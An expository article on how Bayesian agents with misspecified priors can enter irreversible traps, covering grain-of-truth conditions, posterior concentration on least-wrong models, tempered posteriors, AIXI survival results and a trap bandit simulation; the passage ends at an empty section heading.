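# Prior misspecification and traps outside the support of an agent's model class

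## What is a trap, and when does an agent's prior leave out the truth?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of weights a reasoner gives to rival hypotheses before seeing any data. The prior is misspecified if it gives the true hypothesis zero weight. A forecaster with a misspecified prior makes bad forecasts, sometimes forever. An agent also acts on its forecasts, and some actions have irreversible effects. If none of the agent's hypotheses allows for a particular disaster, the agent can cause that disaster while calculating the risk to be zero.

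The problem arises in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to act from rewards. Much of that theory deals with small worlds, such as board games or rows of slot machines, in which the agent can try everything and start again. The results relevant here concern general environments, where what happens next may depend on the entire past and some mistakes have lasting effects.

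### The agent, its environment and its prior

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of everything before step t. A policy π gives the probability π(aₜ | h) of each action after any history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(oₜrₜ | h, aₜ) of each pair of observation and reward after any history and action. μ is the true environment, the one the agent actually faces.

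The agent wants reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value of policy π in environment ν, from history h onwards, is

V(π, ν | h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen when π acts in ν. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of a reward now. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 for ever has value 1 and a reward of 0 for ever has value 0. This is the formulation that Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use for their study of cautious agents, and most of the work on the subject differs from it only in detail.

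Since the agent does not know μ, it works with a model class M, a list (possibly infinite) of the environments it can entertain, and a prior w, which gives each environment ν in the list a weight w(ν). The weights add up to 1. As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

w(ν | h) = w(ν)·ν(h) / Σ w(ν′)·ν′(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, taking the agent's actions as fixed, and the sum runs over every ν′ in M. Models that predicted the history well gain weight, and models that predicted it badly lose weight. To plan, the agent treats the world as a mixture of its models, usually written ξ, and picks the policy with the highest average value, Σ w(ν | h)·V(π, ν | h). *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from the same mixture and the same rule for choosing a policy.

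The support of the prior is the set of models ν with w(ν) > 0. Bayes' rule updates a model's weight by multiplying it, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a thesis on Bayesian agents in general environments, says that a hypothesis with a prior of zero counts as refuted from the beginning and that no evidence can bring it back. Leaving a model off the list therefore has the same effect as including it with zero weight.

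### Regret and traps

Regret measures what an agent loses by not knowing its environment. Over m steps, the regret of π in μ is

R(π, μ, m) = max E[ r₁ + … + rₘ under π′ ] − E[ r₁ + … + rₘ under π ]

with the maximum taken over all policies π′, including those that only someone who knew μ would think of choosing. An agent that learns its environment makes mistakes early and then fewer of them, so its regret grows more slowly than m and its loss per step shrinks towards zero. Theorists call such regret sublinear. Linear regret means that the agent goes on losing a fixed share of the available reward however long it lives.

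*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces linear regret on any agent that reaches it. A state here is a summary of the past that suffices to predict what comes next; in a general environment, the full history takes its place. The paper also gives a formula for the actions that avoid traps. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the best value still obtainable after taking action a in state s, and let Q⁰(s, a) be its limit as γ approaches 1, which gives the distant future more and more weight. The safe actions in s are those with the highest Q⁰(s, a). Any other action permanently lowers the best long-run value the agent can obtain.

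*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners, defines a trap more narrowly, as a state with no exit and very low reward. Kosoy's broader definition also covers a dead end that gives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever, if the agent could have had 1 at every step instead. The agent then loses 0.4 per step, and its experience may never reveal the loss. The broader sense is the useful one here, so a trap means any state or history after which much long-run value is lost whatever the agent does.

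Asymptotic optimality, a common alternative to regret, requires that the agent's value approach the best value obtainable from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that every policy does equally badly inside a trap, so an agent that has fallen into one is optimal by this standard. Regret over the whole history still counts the reward the agent lost by falling in.

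### Two environments that no algorithm can master together

Kosoy's example of a trap has two actions, a and b, and two states, s₁ and s₂. In environment μ₁, the agent starts in s₁ and receives a reward of 1 at each step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment, μ₂, swaps the two actions, so always taking b gives a reward of 1 at each step, and taking a leads to the state where the reward is always 0. Leike gives nearly the same example, calling the two outcomes heaven and hell, and credits it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

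An agent that knows it is in μ₁ or μ₂, but not which, has to choose its first action before it has seen anything. Suppose its policy takes action a first with probability p. In μ₁ it falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − p, and its regret over m steps is then m, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)m. In μ₂ the same reasoning gives at least pm. These two bounds add up to m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more. Tossing a coin to choose the first action makes the bounds equal but doesn't reduce their sum. Learning fast doesn't help either, because although the agent knows which environment it is in after one step, it can't use that knowledge if the step has already trapped it.

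A Bayesian agent chooses between a and b using only its prior. With weight w on μ₁ and 1 − w on μ₂, it expects a value of w from a and 1 − w from b (assuming it keeps to whichever action turns out well). If w = 0.99 and the truth is μ₂, it takes a, expects 0.99 and gets 0. Bayes' rule then correctly moves all the weight to μ₂, but too late to help. If w = 1, μ₁ is the only model in the support and it assigns probability zero to a reward of 0, so applying Bayes' rule after that reward requires dividing by zero.

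So an agent that reliably avoids traps must rely on something other than its own trials. According to Kosoy, this can be prior knowledge that somebody has written into the algorithm, or a human who stays available while the agent learns (Kosoy's own algorithm hands doubtful actions to an advisor). Ebtekar and Cohen likewise hold that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, and an agent that learns only by trying cannot predict which.

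The example leaves out the warning signs that real dangers tend to have. A person who has never fallen off a cliff still keeps back from the edge, but a sign helps only an agent that already connects it with the danger or assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes. Either way, the agent needs some knowledge before it acts, and the example shows what happens when it has none. Plaut and colleagues make the second kind of assumption, that what a mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and combine it with letting the agent ask the mentor for help.

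### Three faults in a prior, and bad luck

In the two-environment example, the agent's hypotheses included the truth, but the agent didn't know which hypothesis was true. The prior itself can also be at fault, in ways that need different remedies.

The most obvious fault in a prior is that it gives the true environment zero weight. A forager might consider only rules of the form "caps of this colour are safe to eat", in a wood where the gills, not the caps, distinguish edible mushrooms from deadly ones. None of these rules is true. More evidence will favour whichever colour happens to do best, but that rule will keep failing. The failures are at least visible, and a forager who survived enough of them might begin to doubt the whole list. Bayes' rule alone would not produce that doubt, because it only moves weight among the colours.

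If the prior gives the true environment a negligible but positive weight, Bayes' rule can still correct the error. Suppose a family buys a house by a river and puts the chance that the valley is prone to flooding at one in a million, when in fact it floods about one year in twenty. A piece of evidence that is twice as probable if the valley floods as if it does not will double the odds. Twenty independent pieces like this multiply the odds by about a million, which brings the family to even odds. Old watermarks and neighbours' stories might provide enough evidence. Only a flood would settle the question, and until one comes, living there makes the error worse, because each dry year is slightly more probable if the valley never floods. Ten dry years in a row cut the family's odds by a further 40 per cent.

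A model class is most treacherous when it predicts ordinary events well but contains no model of the trap. Suppose a tenant can correctly predict how long the gas heater takes to warm the room, what it costs to run in January, and which noises are harmless, but has never heard of carbon monoxide. On the night a bird's nest blocks the flue, the room warms up as usual. Here too the true environment has zero weight, because none of the tenant's models matches it everywhere. But one of them matches it on every history the tenant has lived through and differs from it only where the danger lies. So the tenant, unlike the forager, would see no failed predictions before the last evening, even though the model of the trap is missing.

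An agent can also end badly through luck, even if its prior is correct. A patient who knows correctly that an operation kills one person in ten thousand, and that the untreated disease kills half, is right to have the operation, even though it may kill them. The patient's regret in the technical sense is zero, because regret compares averages and the best informed policy would have made the same choice. Luck can also determine which environment the agent gets. Suppose chance picks μ₁ or μ₂ with equal probability, and the agent gives each a weight of one half. Half of such agents end in the trap with the largest possible regret, although their priors contained no error. To show that a prior was wrong, one therefore has to look beyond the outcome and compare the probability the agent gave to the danger with the danger's actual probability, or with the probability the agent's information warranted.

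### The grain of truth

The condition that rules out a misspecified prior is short: w(μ) > 0. Theorists call it realizability, or say that the prior has a grain of truth. In terms of the agent's mixture ξ, it means that

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ)·μ(h) for every history h

so that nothing which can really happen has probability zero in the agent's eyes. The phrase comes from game theory, where the condition is hard to meet because each player's hypotheses must make room for the other players, a difficulty that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) take up in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The condition excludes the forager's prior and the tenant's. It does not exclude the family's, since one in a million is a grain, and a prior can satisfy the condition while giving the agent no practical protection.

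Standard learning guarantees assume either that the agent's prior gives the true model some probability (a grain of truth) or that no mistake is permanent. To learn, an agent needs either a true model that the evidence can move it towards or the freedom to try actions and recover from the bad ones. Without either, it can stay wrong about an action until it takes it, and can then be unable to recover from the loss.

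Theorists have two main ways to ensure that an agent can recover from its mistakes. One is to assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues remark that such an environment holds no real danger. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or treat damage from earlier episodes as given. Guarantees of this kind are acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery because, as Kosoy notes, algorithms that have good ones for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

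Work that allows for traps usually assumes a grain of truth instead. Leike, Cohen and Hutter, and Ebtekar and Cohen all assume that μ belongs to the model class. Engineers who design controllers for physical systems make a similar assumption when they require the real dynamics to lie inside a set of candidate dynamics. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) acknowledges that unmodelled dynamics can put the truth outside the set, and that the safety guarantee may then fail. It also identifies a weaker condition that would still keep the system safe, namely that the worst case in the model is at least as bad as what the real system does.

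## What does a Bayesian come to believe when the true environment is not among its hypotheses?

Forecasting is the simpler case to start with, because a forecaster who only observes cannot fall into a trap. The history h then contains only observations. If the prior has a grain of truth, the forecasts become as good as those of someone who knew μ, but otherwise they can stay bad forever while the forecaster grows more certain of them.

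### Merging with the truth

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two forecasters with different priors who see the same data will come to agree, provided that one of them rules out nothing that the other thinks possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out the theorem and its proof. One of the two forecasters can be the truth itself. If every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under the forecaster's mixture ξ, then, with μ-probability 1, the largest gap

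| μ(A | h) − ξ(A | h) |

over all future events A shrinks to zero as the history grows. The event A can be as near as "the next flip is heads" or as remote as "heads never comes up again". A grain of truth meets the condition, because ξ(A) is then at least w(μ)·μ(A).

The proof uses the ratio μ(h)/ξ(h), which can never exceed 1/w(μ) when the prior has a grain of truth. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its present value, and a bounded quantity with that property must converge. Further observations then hardly change the ratio, which is possible only if μ and ξ give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

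Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, stresses that this requires few assumptions. The list of models can be any countable one that contains the truth. The observations need not be independent, and the world need not repeat itself. It need not even be possible to tell from the data which model is true, since two models that come to make identical forecasts can share the weight forever.

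Hutter also counts mistakes for the case in which every model makes definite rather than probabilistic forecasts. Suppose the forecaster always predicts whatever the models with most of the remaining weight predict. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of that weight but never the true model, so the forecaster makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) mistakes. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million, that is fewer than twenty mistakes, however long the forecaster runs. But the mistakes can come arbitrarily late. If a favoured model predicts ones for ever, and the true sequence is n ones followed by zeros, the forecaster makes its only mistake after n correct forecasts, and n can be any size.

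The theorem requires the prior to put positive weight on the truth itself, but a forecaster can often predict well under a weaker condition. Suppose the prior spreads its weight smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, so that each exact bias has weight zero. As QuantEcon shows, the forecast for the next flip still converges to the true bias, because the prior gives positive weight to models arbitrarily close to the truth. The forecast for the entire future sequence, however, never merges with the true distribution. If the true bias is 0.65, the long-run share of heads will be 0.65 with probability 1, but this forecaster gives that exact share probability zero however many flips it has seen. For most purposes this does no harm. The serious failures arise when the prior also gives no weight to models close to the truth.

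*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives a Bayesian reading of the theorem, as a description of a forecaster's belief that the other forecaster's predictions will converge with its own. A forecaster with a misspecified prior can be as certain of this as any other forecaster.

### How far a true model can sink, and how long it takes to rise

Even with a grain of truth, an unlucky run of data can count against the true model. Cohen and Hutter bound the damage by following the inverse of its posterior weight, 1/w(μ | h), which equals ξ(h)/(w(μ)·μ(h)). A new observation x multiplies this quantity by ξ(x | h)/μ(x | h), and x occurs with probability μ(x | h). The average factor is therefore the sum of ξ(x | h) over everything that can occur, which is at most 1, so the inverse weight has no tendency to rise. For any non-negative quantity like this (a martingale, if the average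 stays exactly level), Doob's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching c times the starting value to 1/c. Otherwise a gambler could buy at the starting price, sell at c times that price, and make money on average from a bet that is at best fair. It follows that

P( w(μ | h) ever falls to w(μ)/c or below ) ≤ 1/c

If the true model starts with a weight of one in ten, the chance that its weight ever falls to one in a thousand is at most 1 per cent. But the bound is relative to the starting weight, so a true model that starts at one in a million can stay near there for a long time without violating it.

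How long depends on how fast the evidence comes in. Suppose a single rival ν holds nearly all the weight and the observations are independent. Each observation x adds ln(μ(x)/ν(x)) to the log odds in favour of the truth, and the average addition is the KL divergence

KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) · ln( μ(x)/ν(x) )

which is positive unless the two distributions are the same. The log odds start at about −ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth, so they reach zero after roughly

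n ≈ ln(1/w) / KL(μ‖ν)

observations. Take the family by the river, who gave one in a million to the true model, on which the valley floods one year in twenty. Let their favoured model allow one flood in a thousand years. A flood multiplies the odds for the true model by 50, and a dry year cuts them by about 5 per cent, which averages out at a KL divergence of 0.148 per year. Since ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, the family reaches even odds after about 93 years and four or five floods.

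A smaller prior weight lengthens the wait only a little, and even a weight of one in a trillion would only double it. The divergence matters far more. It is zero on the tenant's ordinary nights with the gas heater, so no number of those nights would help, even if the true model had been on the tenant's list.

### The least wrong model

When the true environment μ is not among the hypotheses, the odds between any two models still change as before, but both models are wrong. The log odds for ν over ν′ grow on average by KL(μ‖ν′) − KL(μ‖ν) per observation, so the weight moves towards whichever model has the smaller divergence from the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the set of models closest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification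 in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to very large model classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates, provided the prior puts enough weight near the closest model and the class is not too complex.

A coin shows what this means in practice. The coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 or 0.7, and gives them equal weight. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds for 0.4 are

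(0.4 · 0.6)⁵⁰ / (0.7 · 0.3)⁵⁰ = (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 800 to 1

After 200 flips of a fair coin, half of them heads, the odds are about 630,000 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis, and the forecaster is almost certain of it. It would pay 59 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next flip is tails, and would lose an average of 9 cents each time it bought one.

The forecaster could have given heads the correct probability of 0.5 by keeping two thirds of the weight on 0.4 and one third on 0.7. Bayesian updating moves away from this mixture because the weights represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and the evidence seems to resolve that uncertainty. QuantEcon's *Incorrect Models* works through the same error for someone who believes that one of two wage distributions was selected once at the start, when in fact the selection is made again each period.

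The least wrong model in KL divergence can also be badly wrong about what matters most. Suppose a harbour clerk records each day whether the wind is easterly, which is true half the time, and whether a ship sinks, which happens one day in a thousand. One model has the right probability for easterly winds but puts sinkings at one day in a million, while another has the right probability for sinkings but puts easterly winds at 40 per cent. The error about sinkings adds 0.006 per day to the first model's KL divergence, and the error about the wind adds 0.020 to the second's. After a thousand days, with easterly winds on half of them and one ship lost, the odds are about two million to one for the model that underestimates sinkings. That model would still be narrowly ahead if it put sinkings at one day in a trillion, though the first sinking would have eliminated it if it had put them at exactly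 zero.

As the last two cases suggest, a Bayesian's conclusions can depend heavily on the exact size of a tiny probability. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, shows this with outliers. The penalty for an observation grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so removing one extreme observation can change the conclusion. Jewson also warns against trusting the error bars. In a continuous family of models, the posterior still narrows around the best-fitting parameter, but its width no longer measures how far off the estimate is likely to be, and more data generally does not fix this.

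Sometimes no single model is closest. If the two hypotheses for the fair coin are that heads has probability 0.4 or 0.6, they are equally wrong, and the log odds between them follow a random walk. An ordinary imbalance after 100 flips, 55 heads to 45 tails, turns even odds into 58 to 1 in favor of 0.6. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* describes such a case, in which the balance between two equally wrong models swings from nearly all one way to nearly all the other without settling. Berk's paper contains another example in which the posterior fails to converge.

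Biologists face a similar problem when they reconstruct evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes analyses of large molecular datasets that give increasingly strong support to an incorrect tree when the candidate trees are nearly equally good, or equally bad. New priors on branch lengths improved the results.

### When the closest model keeps changing

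Berk's result concerns observations that all come from one distribution, but a forecaster can also be wrong to assume that such a distribution exists. Suppose it believes that coin flips are independent with an unknown bias, and gives every bias equal weight. After seeing H heads in n flips, it assigns probability (H + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, this forecast approaches one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast that any fixed bias can give.

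Laplace's rule fails on a different sequence, in which the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of a long run of heads, about two thirds of all flips so far have been heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds, just before a run of tails longer than the entire history. By the end of that run, the share of heads has fallen to about one third. The forecast keeps swinging between one third and two thirds for ever, and it favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of every run. Over the first twenty runs, or about a million flips, guessing the favoured side would be wrong some 350,000 times, while always guessing the same side as the last flip would be wrong about twenty times.

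The posterior gives no sign that the true environment is missing from the hypotheses. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove that, whatever the sequence of data, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the frequencies observed so far. After a million flips, the standard deviation of the forecaster's posterior over the bias is less than 0.0005, yet its estimate will move by a third during the next run. For worlds with regularities that no single model captures, one response is to replace the single prior with a set of distributions. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews situations with a further complication, in which the observer's own actions affect the data.

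### A good approximation that Bayes' rule passes over

A wrong model class can do harm even when it contains a model good enough for the purpose. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, gave an example using linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. The task was to predict a number y from a list of inputs. The candidate models were linear formulas using the first p inputs, with p from 0 to 50, and all of them assumed that the random noise in y is the same size everywhere.

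A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On tails, the inputs were random and y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. On heads, all the inputs and y were exactly zero. Every candidate was therefore wrong about the noise, which was present in only half the data. But the candidates included the correct four-input formula, which was closest to the truth in KL divergence and had substantial prior weight.

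Standard Bayesian inference still did badly. The posterior favoured formulas with far more than four inputs, which fitted the noise as if it were a pattern, and its predictions were less accurate than the posterior implied. It recovered only with very large samples, and allowing up to 100 inputs delayed the recovery further. This suggests that with infinitely many formulas it would never recover, though Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this for their regression problem. When they gave every data point the same amount of noise, so that the model class was correct, standard Bayes did excellently and the extra formulas did no harm.

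The data points at zero cause the trouble because all the formulas make nearly the same prediction there, while the complicated ones disagree elsewhere. A mixture of many complicated formulas therefore makes predictions that are certain at zero and uncertain elsewhere, which matches the uneven noise better than any single formula can. Bayes' rule favors the mixture because it assigns the data higher probability, even though its average prediction of y is worse. This does not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart, whose theorem requires stronger conditions than are needed when the model is correct.

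The repair is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, known as the learning rate:

w(ν | h, η) ∝ w(ν) · ν(h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the forecaster never learns. To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen go through the data in order and, for each candidate value, add up the expected losses from predicting with a single model drawn at random from the tempered posterior. They keep the value with the smallest total. Because this scores models individually, a posterior full of models that disagree does poorly. In one version of the problem, with 100 data points, the method gave an η of about 0.4.

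The tempered posterior worked well here. It needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy as when the model class was correct, as expected when half the data points carry almost no information. With a correct model class, it was only slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by Bayes' rule did not work, since that tends to pick values close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they designed the problem to be nasty and leave open how often real data behave like this. Jewson lists several other ways to set η, but notes that a single value cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

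### Zero weight and impossible observations

Tempering helps a forecaster find the best model it has, but it cannot add a missing one, because a model with zero prior weight keeps zero weight whatever power the likelihood is raised to. A model that starts with positive weight also permanently falls to zero if it gives probability zero to something that then happens, as Cohen and Hutter note. One misread instrument could eliminate the true model this way if that model did not allow for misreadings.

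If every model in the support gave probability zero to what has just happened, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, as it did for the agent that was certain of μ₁. In *Bayesian Learning*, Baley and Veldkamp (2022) therefore state the rule only for events with nonzero probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart define 0/0 as 0, which gives the formula a value, but the weights then add up to 0 instead of 1, so there is no posterior to forecast with. Bayesian theory doesn't specify what to do next, so the forecaster's designer has to decide beforehand whether it should stop, call for help or start again with other models.

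Such a breakdown is at least noticeable. The forecaster who considers only 0.4 and 0.7 will never encounter one, because both hypotheses give some probability to every sequence of flips, so Bayes' rule always returns a well-defined answer. Correct updating is little reassurance. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, shows that if the prior gives some weight to each of finitely many possibilities, almost any posterior could have come from applying Bayes' rule correctly to some wrong model of the evidence.

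## How does a confident agent come to enter a trap it gave little or no probability?

An agent's forecasts guide its actions, and its actions determine what evidence it sees next. A bad prior can therefore lead an agent towards a trap and keep it from learning about the trap in time.

### From the prior to the action

Suppose a courier can save $5 per trip by driving a $50,000 van across a frozen lake instead of taking the road around it. The courier is almost sure that the ice is thick enough, but gives a weight of one in a thousand to a model in which a warm spring has thinned the ice from below. In that model, each crossing has a one in fifty chance of sinking the van. The courier therefore puts the chance of sinking on the next crossing at one in 50,000, which makes the expected loss $1. Since the shortcut saves $5, the courier crosses. If there is a spring, the expected loss is actually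 $1,000 per crossing.

An agent that weighs one step at a time takes the risky action whenever

ρ · q · L < g

where ρ is the weight it gives to worlds that contain the trap, q is the chance that the action springs the trap in such a world, L is the loss and g is the gain from taking the risk. A small ρ can still protect the agent if L is large enough. With a million dollars' worth of medicine in the van, the courier's expected loss would be $21, and the courier would take the road. But if the courier has never thought of springs, ρ is zero, and the inequality holds for any cargo.

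Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare averaging over models to a committee vote. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If that member is in the minority, the committee can approve a harmful action even though that member correctly predicted the harm.

Planning adds a further danger because a planner searches for the action with the best forecast. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, notes that this search can amplify a model's errors. Suppose one of a hundred routes across the lake passes over the spring. A courier who picked routes at random would take it about once in a hundred crossings. But if the spring's warmth also keeps that route clear of snow, it will look like the fastest, and a courier who always picks the route that looks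 fastest will take it every time.

The survey separates this kind of error from a gap in the planner's objective. A courier who knows all about the spring but doesn't have to pay for lost vans may cross anyway. Better knowledge of the ice would not help, because the fault is in the courier's goal.

### What survival teaches

The courier may learn about the spring before the van sinks if thin ice creaks, but if it gives no sign, the courier gets no evidence about the spring without crossing.

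Each safe crossing lowers the agent's odds of a spring, just as each dry year lowered the odds of flooding for the family by the river. Each crossing multiplies the odds by 0.98, because the spring model gave a safe crossing a probability of 98 per cent and the thick-ice model gave it 100 per cent. After thirty safe crossings, the weight on the spring model has fallen from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,800, and the expected loss has fallen from $1 to 55 cents, so the shortcut looks better to the agent than it did at the start.

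Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result. They study AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior gives some weight to every environment that a program can simulate or approximate. In their formalism, an agent dies when its environment stops returning observations. For each risky environment μ they construct a safe twin, μ′, by removing the chance of death and scaling up the probabilities of everything else to add up to 1. If a step carries a chance of death d, then surviving it changes the odds as follows:

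new odds of μ against μ′ = (1 − d) · old odds

These odds can never rise while the agent is alive, because only its death would count in favour of μ, and it cannot learn from its own death. Martin and his co-authors also prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual course of action falls towards zero, however high the true chance is. This happens even though μ is in the model class, so a grain of truth does not prevent it. The result is consistent with the theorem on merging opinions, because that theorem allows exceptions of probability zero, and surviving forever under a constant risk of death has probability zero.

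An agent that avoids the danger does not become overconfident in this way. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never changes the odds it assigns to the deadly environment against an otherwise identical one where the jump is safe, and it goes on believing the jump might kill it.

The courier updates correctly. If a thousand couriers each try to cross a lake with a spring thirty times, about 545 will still have their vans at the end, and all of these will trust the ice more than they did at the start. But if only one lake in a thousand has a spring, only about one in 1,800 couriers with thirty safe crossings is on such a lake, so Bayes' rule supports their greater trust. If springs are more common than that among the lakes a courier crosses, the courier's prior is wrong, and safe crossings cannot reveal the error.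 When the van does sink, the weight on the spring jumps to 1, because the thick-ice model gave sinking a probability of zero, but this correction comes too late to save the van.

### The trap bandit

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent in this position. The task has two slot machines, or arms. One pays a reward of 1 on 70 per cent of pulls, the other on 30 per cent, and the agent must learn which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm has a trap, which is a small chance on each pull of a reward of −1000.

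In the main condition, 99 per cent of worlds are risky. Some of the Bayesian agents start with the correct probability of a risky world, 0.99, and others start with 0.01. Each kind has a greedy version, which always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward, and a version that uses Thompson sampling. On each round, the Thompson sampling version draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if it were true. A comparison agent, called infra-Bayesian after a theory of worst-case planning, assigns no probabilities to the two types of world and plans for the worse one, though it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward.

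| Share of risky worlds | Agent's prior risk | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.99 | none | Plans for the worse type | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
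| 0.01 | 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | none | Plans for the worse type | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |

Aryal and his co-authors do not state the chance of a catastrophe per pull or the number of rounds, but the regret figures imply 1 per cent and 100 rounds. With a 1 per cent chance of losing 1000, a pull of the trapped arm yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average. The other arm yields 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret, and 100 pulls add 960, the largest regret in the table. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to the regret, and 100 pulls add 40, the largest regret in the mostly safe worlds.

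These numbers also show why the agent with the wrong prior pulls the trapped arm. Once it knows which arm has the higher average reward, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10ρ, where ρ is its current probability that the world is risky. This is more than the other arm's 0.3 whenever ρ is below 4 per cent. At a ρ of 1 per cent, the agent expects 0.6 per pull.

The agent's early experience then makes it more confident that its world is safe. A reward of 1 has a probability of 0.7 in both types of world, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A reward of 0 has a probability of 0.29 in a risky world and 0.30 in a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of a risky world by 29/30. On average, each safe pull multiplies the odds by about 0.99, so n safe pulls multiply them by about 0.99ⁿ. After 100 safe pulls, the agent's probability of a risky world falls from 1 per cent to about 0.37 per cent.

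An agent that pulled the trapped arm on all 100 rounds would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the observed rate of 0.650. The median regret of 609.6 corresponds to 63.5 trapped pulls. This fits an agent that keeps pulling until the first catastrophe and then stops, because a reward of −1000 is impossible in a safe world. Regret is calculated from the expected loss of each pull, whatever its outcome, so the runs with a regret of 960 are those in which the agent pulled the trapped arm 100 times without a catastrophe to correct its belief that the world was safe.

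With the correct prior, the greedy agent's median regret is that of a single trapped pull. The agent can't tell at first which arm has the trap, so its first pull has an even chance of landing on the trapped arm. After that, it treats a win as a reason to leave an arm, because the more rewarding arm is probably the trapped one. A misleading run of early rewards can still keep it on the trapped arm for a while, and its 95th-percentile regret corresponds to fifteen trapped pulls.

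Thompson sampling helps little. With the wrong prior, it initially draws a risky world only about once in a hundred rounds and chooses the higher-reward arm in the others. Its median regret is slightly lower than the greedy agent's, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the difference may be due to chance. With the correct prior, its catastrophe rate was 0.075, compared with 0.040 for the greedy agent. Only the trapped arm gives information about the trap, so exploration does not help here the way it usually helps an agent that has settled on one arm too early.

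The agent that plans for the worse type of world does exactly as well in the risky worlds as the greedy agent with the correct prior, without needing that prior. But when only 1 per cent of worlds are risky, its median regret is 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian, because it plays the lower-reward arm on nearly every round. The higher-reward arm then averages 0.6 per pull, catastrophes included, so the cautious agent loses about 30 on average over 100 rounds. Planning for the worse type gives a better average result only if more than about 4 per cent of worlds are risky. A designer who knew whether the true share was above or below 4 per cent could also have given the Bayesian agent a good enough prior.

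### Negligible weight and zero weight

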